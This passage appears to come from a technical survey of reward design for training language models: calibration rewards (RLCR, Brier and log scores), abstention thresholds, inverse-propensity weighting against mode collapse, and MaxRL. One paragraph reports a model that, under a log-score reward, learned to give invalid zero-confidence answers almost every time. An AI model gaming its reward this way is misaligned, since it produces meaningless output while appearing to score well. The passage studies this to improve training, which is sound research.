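When the model replaces an answer with one that is slightly more likely to be right, it more often receives λ and loses S(p, 1), and less often loses S(p, 0). Its expected reward changes in proportion to λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The small change in stated confidence has no effect to first order, because the honest report was already the best one. With the Brier score, the difference in losses is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a correct answer is enough to give the likelier answer the higher expected reward.

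With the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward for a correct answer can always outweigh it. If a correct answer earns one point, an honest model's expected score is p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is +0.09 for the favourite at 70% but −0.07 for the outsider at 60%. An invented answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it beats any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The log score would therefore lead the model to give nonsense when it should dissent. Restricting confidence to between 1% and 99% would solve the problem if the developer also raised the reward for a correct answer to at least ln 99, or about 4.6 points.

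Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier score, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, which brought both its accuracy and its calibration error to zero.

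The log score did much less damage on real questions. On a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, it produced 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier score. Leaving out the correctness term was far more harmful. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, even though it had already been trained for accuracy.

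### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which provides several paragraphs with each question. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For training, they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion that spoiled proper scores for forecasting models.

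They also repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. The table compares RLCR with the 1-or-0 reward. Its figures for performance outside the training domain are averages over five or six other datasets.

| Model and training data | Reward | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
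| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | 56.2% | **0.21** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1 or 0 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | **0.10** | 50.9% | **0.25** |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 1 or 0 | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 61.3% | **0.09** | 49.3% | **0.20** |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 1 or 0 | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
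| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 61.8% | **0.23** | 65.6% | **0.17** |

Accuracy within the training domain fell by less than one percentage point in every pair, while calibration improved everywhere. The improvement outside the domain is impressive, but calibration errors of around 0.2 there are still large.

A model that answers 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly could achieve a low calibration error by stating 62% confidence in every answer, but its Brier score would be about 0.235. The RLCR model scored a better 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

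Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Asking the 1-or-0 model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip this analysis, the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens.

The RLCR model's confidence was still sometimes inconsistent across repeated samples of the same question. Its confidence in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA, but they were often higher on other datasets. A model could therefore give the favourite 70% in one sample and the outsider 60% in the next. Each answer would look like a considered judgment, but at least one confidence must be too high.

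Reinforcement learning can also fail to change the stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 study of self-distillation, tested a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The experimenters tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure does not refute RLCR.

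One likely cause is that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces, a limitation that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) emphasises. If every sample gives the favourite answer with 90% confidence, they all earn the same reward, and GRPO gets no signal that 70% would be better.

### Direct training on the confidence score

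Critics of this approach argue that a developer who knows the correct answer does not need reinforcement learning to teach calibration. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) argues for models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should handle a letter from a court. Such a model gives every option a probability without writing out any reasoning.

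Their argument starts from a reinforcement-learning scheme that picks option a with the model's own probability p_a and gives a reward of c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the random choice, the update to the model is exactly half the update from directly minimising the Brier score summed over the options. The two methods therefore have the same best solution, but sampling adds noise to reinforcement learning.

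The running example shows how large this noise can be. Suppose the model gives the outsider 10% and the outsider is correct. Nine times in ten, the model picks the favourite, and the update pushes the outsider's probability up with a strength of 1. One time in ten, it picks the outsider, and the push has a strength of 9. The average is 1.8, which is the push that direct training on the Brier score gives every time.

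Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, tested the argument on small biomedical text models. A published recipe that added a reinforcement-learning term to ordinary supervised training scored 2.5 to 3.0 points lower in chance-adjusted accuracy than supervised training on the log score alone. Most of the deficit came from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which magnified the noisy term between 3.6 and 15 times. Removing the division and comparing each reward with the average of the others recovered most of it. After temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted on separate data, no training method was clearly better calibrated than plain supervised training.

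This evidence covers models that choose from a list. A chat model that reasons before answering an open question doesn't start with a probability for every possible answer, and it must still learn which reasoning leads to correct answers. Antunes and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is the right tool when the developer can observe only whether the chosen action succeeded.

The argument is stronger for the confidence that follows an answer. Once a verifier has marked the answer, the developer can calculate the Brier loss for every possible confidence without having the model sample any of them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses this kind of direct signal, with the model producing its confidence through a separate numerical output instead of as text. The study found that written confidences cluster on a few values that correct and incorrect answers share, even after RLCR,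 and that its own method gave the best accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. The self-distillation study also used supervised training, starting from the same Qwen3-14B model on which reinforcement learning had failed, and reached a calibration error of 0.031 on its training domain.

Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, with supervision, to predict which of the 1-or-0 model's answers were correct. On HotpotQA this classifier had a Brier score of 0.22, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. On mathematics it was slightly better, at 0.15 against 0.17. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR did better after HotpotQA training, at 0.21 against 0.27, but after mathematics training it only tied with the better of two classifiers, at 0.28. Supervised training can thus match much of RLCR's benefit, but it requires running a second large model.

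### Several answers with probabilities

Any method that reports one answer with one confidence can obscure low-prior alternatives. When there are only two possible answers, 70% confidence in one implies 30% for the other. But on an open question, the remaining 30% could be spread over any number of answers, and the reader can't tell whether the model assigned much of it to a particular one.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list K different answers after a single chain of reasoning, each with its own confidence. The reward is

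number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correctness)² over the K answers.

In the running example, a model that lists both answers always includes the correct one, so only the confidences affect its reward. Listing the favourite at 70% and the outsider at 30% gives an expected reward of 0.79. Copying the consensus at 90% and 10% gives 0.75, and overstating the outsider at 60% gives 0.70. The model can now state the outsider's 30% chance without asserting that the outsider is correct.

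When there are more candidates than places on the list, the best list contains the most likely ones. Suppose a model gives three answers chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and may list two. Listing the first two earns an average of 0.57, and replacing the second with the third lowers this to about 0.50. An answer that goes against the consensus therefore gets a place only if it is more probable than the alternatives, with no bonus for being unpopular.

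Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit a patient's symptoms, the list model scored 0.77 on a measure of correct diagnoses found, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model. The list model used an average of 510 tokens for three answers instead of 1,378, because it did not have to repeat its reasoning. The improvement depended on training, since prompting the single-answer model for a list lowered its score to 0.49.

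With the list, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The reward counts correct answers anywhere on the list, so putting the best one first earns nothing extra, although Puri and colleagues found that the model usually did put its likeliest answer first. A user who reads only the first line would do better with the single-answer model.

On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, listing three solutions also raised the accuracy of the first one from 27% to 48%. The gain in variety is harder to judge because Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees differed. In their own example, two of the three "different" programs use the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths.

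The most serious problem for low-prior answers appeared on HotpotQA. With key paragraphs missing, the three-answer list contained the correct answer only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. But the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%, and training did not eliminate this tendency. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR.

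The habit would be harmless in the two-answer example, where one of the candidates must be correct. On an open question, it inflates the stated chance of every unlikely answer on the list. If three answers share 100% of the confidence and the list contains the correct answer 27% of the time, the average answer has a stated chance of 33% and a real chance of 9%. That is reckless contrarianism by the definition used here, even though the model asserts none of the answers. An explicit "none of these" entry, which Antunes and colleagues include in their models, would let the model assign the remaining probability to answers not on the list.

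### Confidence targets and abstention

Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets do not require a model to state probabilities. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention loses nothing. Many exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The prompt states the threshold t so that one model can be best at every threshold, answering freely when t is low and cautiously when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

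At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so a model that is 70% sure of the favourite does best to abstain. The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make the expected value of answering +0.1.

These targets are closely linked to RLCR. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q, so averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. A reader who sees a stated confidence of 60% can tell what the model should do at every threshold, while one who sees it abstain at 0.75 learns only that its confidence was below 0.75.

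This loss of detail can hide justified dissent. If the outsider has a 60% chance, naming it scores an average of +0.2 at t = 0.5 but −0.6 at t = 0.75. At the higher threshold the model should therefore abstain, and nobody learns that it considered the outsider more likely than the favourite. Its doubt still improves its score, because a model that trusted the consensus would name the favourite and lose 1.4 points on average.

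A high threshold applies equally to every answer, but low-prior answers need more evidence to reach it. Under the consensus, the favourite has a 90% probability, already above a threshold of 0.75. Evidence has to multiply the outsider's odds by 27 to lift it from 10% to 75%, compared with 9 to make it as likely as the favourite. A developer who wants to hear dissent that is more likely right than wrong should therefore set the threshold t at 0.5, and use higher values only where a wrong answer does enough more harm than silence to justify them.

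All this assumes that models follow the threshold, but tests from 2026 show that many do not. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon reports a similar result from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose but still scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining.

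The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the threshold. Adding one line that told models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised Moon's average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. When forced to answer, the models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so the extra line must have suppressed most of their correct answers. Moon's figures combine popular and unpopular answers, so they don't show whether correct low-prior answers were suppressed more than the rest.

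Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this failure, because it persisted when Moon showed the models a candidate answer with its exact chance of being correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that another set of models kept answering even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for being right. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so the fault lay in how they used that confidence to decide whether to answer.

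Some models respond to confidence thresholds, but imperfectly. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B without any instruction tends to abstain when its confidence is below about 39%. Given an explicit threshold, it puts too little weight on its own confidence, so a rise of one percentage point in confidence offsets a rise of only 0.66 points in the threshold. Models can also abstain far too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%.

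Training has had mixed success. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the correct decision at two thresholds, but the model did not follow other thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test Moon had set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any target. It reports two explanations for earlier failures: that randomly changing targets make the training signal too noisy, and that one model lacks the capacity to serve every target at once.

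A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model, because raising it can then never release more answers. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, adjusted the probability using marked examples, and released only answers that exceeded the threshold. When the marked examples came from the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5. But the method depends on accurate probabilities, and it did worse than the prompt at t = 0.75 when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another.

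Rewarding abstention during training carries a further risk for rare answers. Damani and colleagues point out that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and then it cannot discover that an unusual answer was right. They trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When later told never to abstain, it got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, the same as RLCR, so it had not lost accuracy overall. Its calibration error was 0.31, ten times RLCR's, because it had learned from the reward only whether its confidence was above or below 50%.

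## Rewards divided by the probability of the answer

Each reward in the previous section treats likely and unlikely correct answers the same. An inverse-propensity reward is larger for unlikely correct answers, because it divides the reward for a correct answer by its propensity, the probability that the model gives that answer. If the reward before division is 1, a correct answer that the model gives 10% of the time receives 10, and one that it gives 90% of the time receives 1.11. The method comes from survey statistics, where its benefit and drawback are well understood.

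### Weighting by the chance of observation

Suppose a survey reaches 90% of the people in a city but only 10% of those in the surrounding villages. A plain average of the answers would give the city too much weight. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, divides each person's answer by the chance of reaching that person. Each villager in the sample then counts as ten people, and each city dweller as about 1.11.

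As Datta and Polson (2026) explain in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, this estimator is unbiased. A person with answer Y and probability p of being sampled contributes Y/p if sampled and 0 otherwise, so their average contribution is p × Y/p, which equals Y.

The drawback is high variance when p is small. The same contribution has a variance of Y²(1 − p)/p, which is 0.11Y² when p is 90%, 9Y² when it is 10% and 99Y² when it is 1%. An estimate can therefore be right on average and badly wrong every time. Datta and Polson retell Basu's story of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The circus statistician gives Sambo, a typical elephant, a 99% chance of selection and splits the other 1% evenly among the remaining 49. The estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's weight if the draw picks Sambo, and 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if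 it picks Jumbo, the biggest elephant.

Statisticians often accept a little bias in exchange for steadier estimates. The Hájek estimator divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, and other methods cap the largest weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found that capping reduced variability in simulated medical data but introduced bias, because the largest weights often belonged to rare and informative cases. A developer who caps the reward for rare answers faces the same trade-off.

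Dividing the reward by an answer's probability can't help if the model never produces that answer, because it then never receives the reward, however large. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) describes the related requirement that every propensity lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why expected reward favours common answers

Sinha and colleagues apply inverse-propensity weighting to mode collapse, the loss of variety already described in chat models. Their analysis gives each possible final answer a score, and the model chooses answers with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If training follows the steepest path to a higher expected reward, the score of answer i changes at the rate

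p_i × (r_i − average reward),

where p_i is the answer's probability and r_i its reward. The difference in brackets is the advantage. The factor p_i is there because the model samples common answers more often, so they collect more updates.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, which a model gives 60% and 10% of the time, and one wrong answer, which it gives 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. The common answer's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and the rare one's at 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. The log-odds of the common answer over the rare one grow at 0.15, even though the verifier gives both the same reward. The rare answer becomes less likely because its score rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average of 0.048, so it loses more probability to the common answer than it gains from the wrong one.

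### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one answer is inevitable whenever the objective is expected reward, but their equation supports a weaker conclusion when several answers are equally good. The drift between two correct answers equals the probability of a wrong answer times the gap between the correct answers' probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.5. Once no wrong answers remain, every advantage is zero and the drift stops. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that any split among correct answers, from an even one to a complete collapse, is then a resting point.

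The imbalance between the two correct answers grows while the wrong answer is losing probability. If the correct answers start at 60% and 10% and the wrong answer at 30%, the odds between the correct answers rise from 6 to 1 to about 19 to 1 by the time the wrong answer's share has fallen to 3%. They reach about 60 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.3%, but this second stage takes about eight times as long as the first. In the idealised equation the wrong answer never quite disappears, so the imbalance keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

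Even this drift depends on how we model the effect of training on probabilities. In the model used in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), sampling an answer more often doesn't magnify its update. GRPO then keeps the original proportions among correct answers, and only random variation in small batches can shift them.

That luck can be enough to make one correct answer dominate. If a model gives two correct answers equally often, 16 correct samples contain exactly eight of each only about 20% of the time. In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues started GRPO with equal probabilities for all the correct answers, and it amplified whichever one came up more often by chance until that one dominated. This requires some wrong answers in the group, because GRPO gives every sample zero advantage when all are correct. Once an answer's probability falls far below one over the group size,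 it seldom appears in the samples and is unlikely to recover.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its probability in the base model. Proportional gains alone would leave the odds between two correct answers unchanged, but the paper also proves that more probable correct answers are more likely to gain any probability at all, which makes the odds more uneven.

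Adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, changes the objective. Lochab and colleagues prove that if the bonus is small enough, the best policy splits its probability evenly among the correct answers. But training may not reach the best policy. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a policy to move through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. Choosing evenly among all the routes would lead to the first destination only five times as often as the second. The policy found both destinations early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time.

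### Dividing by the answer's frequency

The corrected reward is r_i/p_i. It cancels the factor p_i in the old equation, and the score of answer i now changes at the rate

r_i − p_i × (sum of the rewards of all possible answers).

In the three-answer question, the rewards sum to 2. The common correct answer's score falls at a rate of 0.2, the rare correct answer's rises at 0.8, and the wrong answer's falls at 0.6. Training stops changing the probabilities when each is proportional to its answer's reward, so the model eventually gives each correct answer half the time and never gives the wrong one.

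This proportionality makes partial credit risky. If one excellent answer earns 1 and ten poor ones earn 0.1 each, the poor answers' rewards also total 1, so the model gives a poor answer half the time. Under ordinary expected reward, the best policy is always to give the excellent answer.

The training algorithm must also treat the probability in the denominator as a constant when it calculates an update. The average of r_i/p_i over the model's own samples is the sum of the rewards over all possible answers, which is the same for every policy. If the algorithm accounted for changes in the denominator, no change to the policy would increase that average.

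The practical version, IPS-GRPO, samples a group of answers and divides each reward by the fraction of the group that gave the same final answer, but is otherwise ordinary GRPO. Suppose ten samples contain a common correct answer six times, a rare correct answer once and a wrong answer three times. Their rewards become 1.67, 10 and 0 per sample, and the group average is 2. The common answer's reward is below average, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct.

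Sinha and colleagues limit extreme rewards by setting a floor on the frequency. With a floor of 0.2, the rare answer earns 5 instead of 10. Counting within a group also limits rewards. An answer that appears once in 16 samples earns at most 16, even if its true propensity is 1% and the exact weight would be 100. Such an answer appears in only about 15% of groups, so on average it receives about 15% of its theoretical credit.

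Counting answers also requires deciding which ones are the same. Two proofs or essays almost never match word for word. If every sample in a group counts as different, they all have the same frequency and the correction does nothing.

The correction also disappears when a group contains only one distinct correct answer. It then multiplies the reward of every correct sample by the same number, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the running example, where either the favourite or the outsider is correct, IPS-GRPO therefore trains the model exactly as GRPO does. IPS-GRPO can only move credit between several correct answers, which is what its experiments measure.

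### Results on hypotheses and molecules

HypoSpace is a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. Depending on the kind of puzzle, the model proposes a diagram of causes and effects that fits some observations, a stack of blocks that fits a view from above, or a logical formula that fits partial data. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a small open model, on about half the puzzles of each kind and tested it on the rest. They measured recovery, the share of all valid answers that appeared somewhere in the model's samples. FlowRL is another method that aims to produce answers in proportion to their reward.

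| Method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | **43.9%** | **90.0%** | **60.7%** |

These large gains appeared on puzzles the model had not seen in training. But recovery doesn't fall when a model also produces invalid answers, so the table doesn't show how often a single answer was right.

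The molecule experiments include a test of quality. A small chemical language model proposed molecules, and a formula scored them from 0 to 1 for predicted binding to a coronavirus protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. In a harder version that allowed only certain chemical reactions and 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found about one.

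More variety came with more high-scoring molecules. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary GRPO, so some of the gain may come from replacing REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO rather than from inverse-propensity weighting.

Sinha and colleagues also varied the group size and the frequency floor on the causal diagrams. The table shows recovery.

| Group size | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.2 |
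|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | **43.9%** |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

Some entries are identical because the floor had no effect. The lowest possible frequency in a group of four is 0.25, which is above all three floors. In a group of eight it is 0.125, which is above the first two. A floor of 0.01 has no effect even in a group of 64.

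Recovery varies more erratically than Sinha and colleagues suggest when they describe a clear trade-off and recommend moderate groups with mild clipping. With a floor of 0.2, doubling the group from 16 to 32 cuts recovery from 43.9% to 25.6%, and doubling it again brings recovery back to 42.2%. The best result, the 43.9% reported in the main comparison, used the strongest clipping they tried. All 15 combinations beat GRPO's 16.0%, though groups of four barely did.

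### Dividing by the model's own probability

The running example has one correct answer per question, so inverse-propensity weighting matters there only if the developer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In reinforcement learning, the average update is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability times its reward times ∇log p, the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of that answer's probability fastest. Only the correct answer has a reward, which is 1/p(correct), so the sum has a single term:

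p(correct) × [1/p(correct)] × ∇log p(correct) = ∇log p(correct).

The probability cancels, leaving the gradient of the log score. Rewarding correct answers in inverse proportion to the model's probability of giving them therefore trains those probabilities as if they were a forecast under a proper scoring rule.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this identity in the opposite direction. They show that supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the log-probability of an expert's answer, amounts to reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward divided by the model's probability of that answer. *GFT* (2026) gives a similar derivation and notes that the equivalent reward is very sparse and has high variance. A developer who already has the correct answer can avoid that variance by training on the answer directly.

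Suppose many questions look alike to the model, the outsider is correct on 30% of them, and the model names it with propensity q. The average push on the outsider's log-odds is then proportional to 0.3 − q, so it is positive when q is below 30%, zero at 30% and negative above 30%. Under the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, the push is −0.4 × q(1 − q), which is negative at every propensity between 0 and 1.

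The inverse-propensity model therefore names the outsider 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 58%, as calculated in the first section, which is 12 percentage points lower than always naming the favourite (70%). A user who asks once gets this lower accuracy and cannot tell from the answer whether the model named the favourite or the outsider.

If a user can ask twice and has a reliable verifier, the inverse-propensity model finds the correct answer 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the model that always repeats the favourite. Without a verifier, the user can recover the full 70% by taking the most common answer from many samples, and can estimate the model's belief from how often each answer appears. The accuracy loss is also smaller when the evidence is strong. If one answer has a 99% chance of being correct, matching that belief lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

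Wu and colleagues argue that the hidden division by probability makes supervised fine-tuning generalise poorly, because expert answers to which the model assigns low probability produce updates that are too strong. They multiply each token's training signal by the token's probability, which cancels the division. On five mathematics tests, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the modified method raised it to 31.6%.

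This is a serious reason not to give rare text too much weight. But an unlikely token in an expert's solution may be an arbitrary choice of words rather than an insight, so the experiment doesn't show that rare correct conclusions deserve less credit. The remedy also weakens training on those conclusions, because it gives a token with a probability of 1% only a hundredth of its usual weight.

### Dividing by a crowd's probability

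A developer who wants to reward dissent from experts might instead divide the reward by the answer's consensus probability. A correct answer then earns a reward of 10 if it is the outsider and 1.11 if it is the favourite. If the model gives the outsider a 30% chance, naming it earns 3.0 on average, while naming the favourite earns 0.78. The model does best by always naming the outsider, even though it is wrong 70% of the time.

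Dividing by the model's own propensities gives exactly the same rewards at first if the model names the outsider 10% of the time. As the model names the outsider more often, the reward for that answer falls. It averages 1.5 at a propensity of 20%, and at 30% both answers average 1.0, so the rewards no longer favor a further shift. The crowd's 10% doesn't change however often the model names the outsider, so dividing by it keeps the average reward for the outsider at 3.0.

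The table compares the policies that each reward produces for three beliefs about the outsider.

| Reward for a correct answer | Belief 11%: names outsider | Accuracy | Belief 30%: names outsider | Accuracy | Belief 60%: names outsider | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 89% | 0% | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 1/own probability | 11% | 80% | 30% | 58% | 60% | 52% |
| 1/crowd's probability | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 60% |

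When rewards are divided by the crowd's probabilities, the model names the outsider whenever it believes the outsider's chance is above 10%. The same weights encourage a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% to report 79%. A model that must name a single answer can't report an exaggerated probability, so it switches its answer to the outsider.

A developer can create this problem without consulting a crowd. Propensities that come from a saved copy of the model and stay unchanged during training act like the opinion of a fixed crowd. The division is self-correcting only while the denominator is updated to match the current model.

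Crowd weights can still work if they also apply to errors. Suppose naming the outsider gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while naming the favourite gains or loses 1.11. If the model believes the outsider has a 30% chance of being correct, naming the outsider averages −4.0 points and naming the favourite averages +0.44. At 60%, the averages are +2.0 for the outsider and −0.22 for the favourite. The model should now name the outsider only when it believes the outsider's chance of being correct exceeds 50%, and a surprising success still earns a much larger reward than an expected one.

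### When the verifier makes a mistake

Dividing by a small probability magnifies the verifier's errors along with its correct judgments. Suppose 15 of 16 samples give the correct answer and one gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Under ordinary GRPO, all 16 get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the mistake has no effect. With inverse-propensity weighting, the wrong answer gets a reward of 16 and each correct one gets 1.07. The average reward is 2, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

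Rare verifier errors can also add up. If a verifier always accepts the correct answer and accepts each of 20 different wrong answers 5% of the time, the average rewards of the wrong answers sum to 1. A model trained to give answers in proportion to their average reward would then be wrong half the time. Under ordinary expected reward, the best policy is to always give the correct answer, since it earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0.05 on average.

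A fixed crowd makes the problem worse. If the crowd gives the right answer 99% and a wrong answer 1%, and the verifier accepts the wrong answer one time in 20, the wrong answer gets an average reward of 5 and the right answer gets 1.01. A small bonus based only on how an answer's rarity ranks within its group would do less damage, because it has a fixed maximum.

Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve low-quality answers if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. HypoSpace could not reveal this problem because its checker compares each answer with a complete list of valid answers, which developers don't have for most open questions.

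### Giving more weight to hard questions

A developer can also weight whole questions by their difficulty while rewarding all correct answers to a question equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one such method, MaxRL, which divides the reward by the question's pass rate, the probability that the model gives any correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate, whereas MaxRL maximises an approximation of the average logarithm of the pass rate.

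The logarithm of a pass rate p equals the infinite series −Σ(1 − p)^k/k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance of failing k times in a row. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and MaxRL keeps more terms as the number of samples grows. MaxRL requires only a small change to GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward as usual, it divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. The table shows how strongly each objective weights a question.

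| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 terms | Log of pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO also emphasises hard questions, but it gives very easy ones the same extra weight, which MaxRL does not.

The method was first tested on image classification, where a developer can also optimise the log score directly. Plain expected reward made little progress from a low starting accuracy, while MaxRL came close to direct optimisation when it had enough samples. The main language-model experiments used MaxRL to train two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four tests. Its pass@k was also higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of the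 eight combinations of model and test.

The advantage may depend on the training setup. *ANCORA* (2026) tried both kinds of division in early, uncontrolled runs and found no large or consistent difference in final performance.

Weighting by question doesn't stop common correct answers from gaining on rare ones. In the question with correct answers at 60% and 10%, the pass rate is 70%, and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The log-odds of the common answer over the rare one grow at 0.21, faster than the 0.15 under expected reward. MaxRL's better pass@k shows that the model finds some correct answer to more questions, whereas HypoSpace recovery measures how many different correct answers it finds to a single question.

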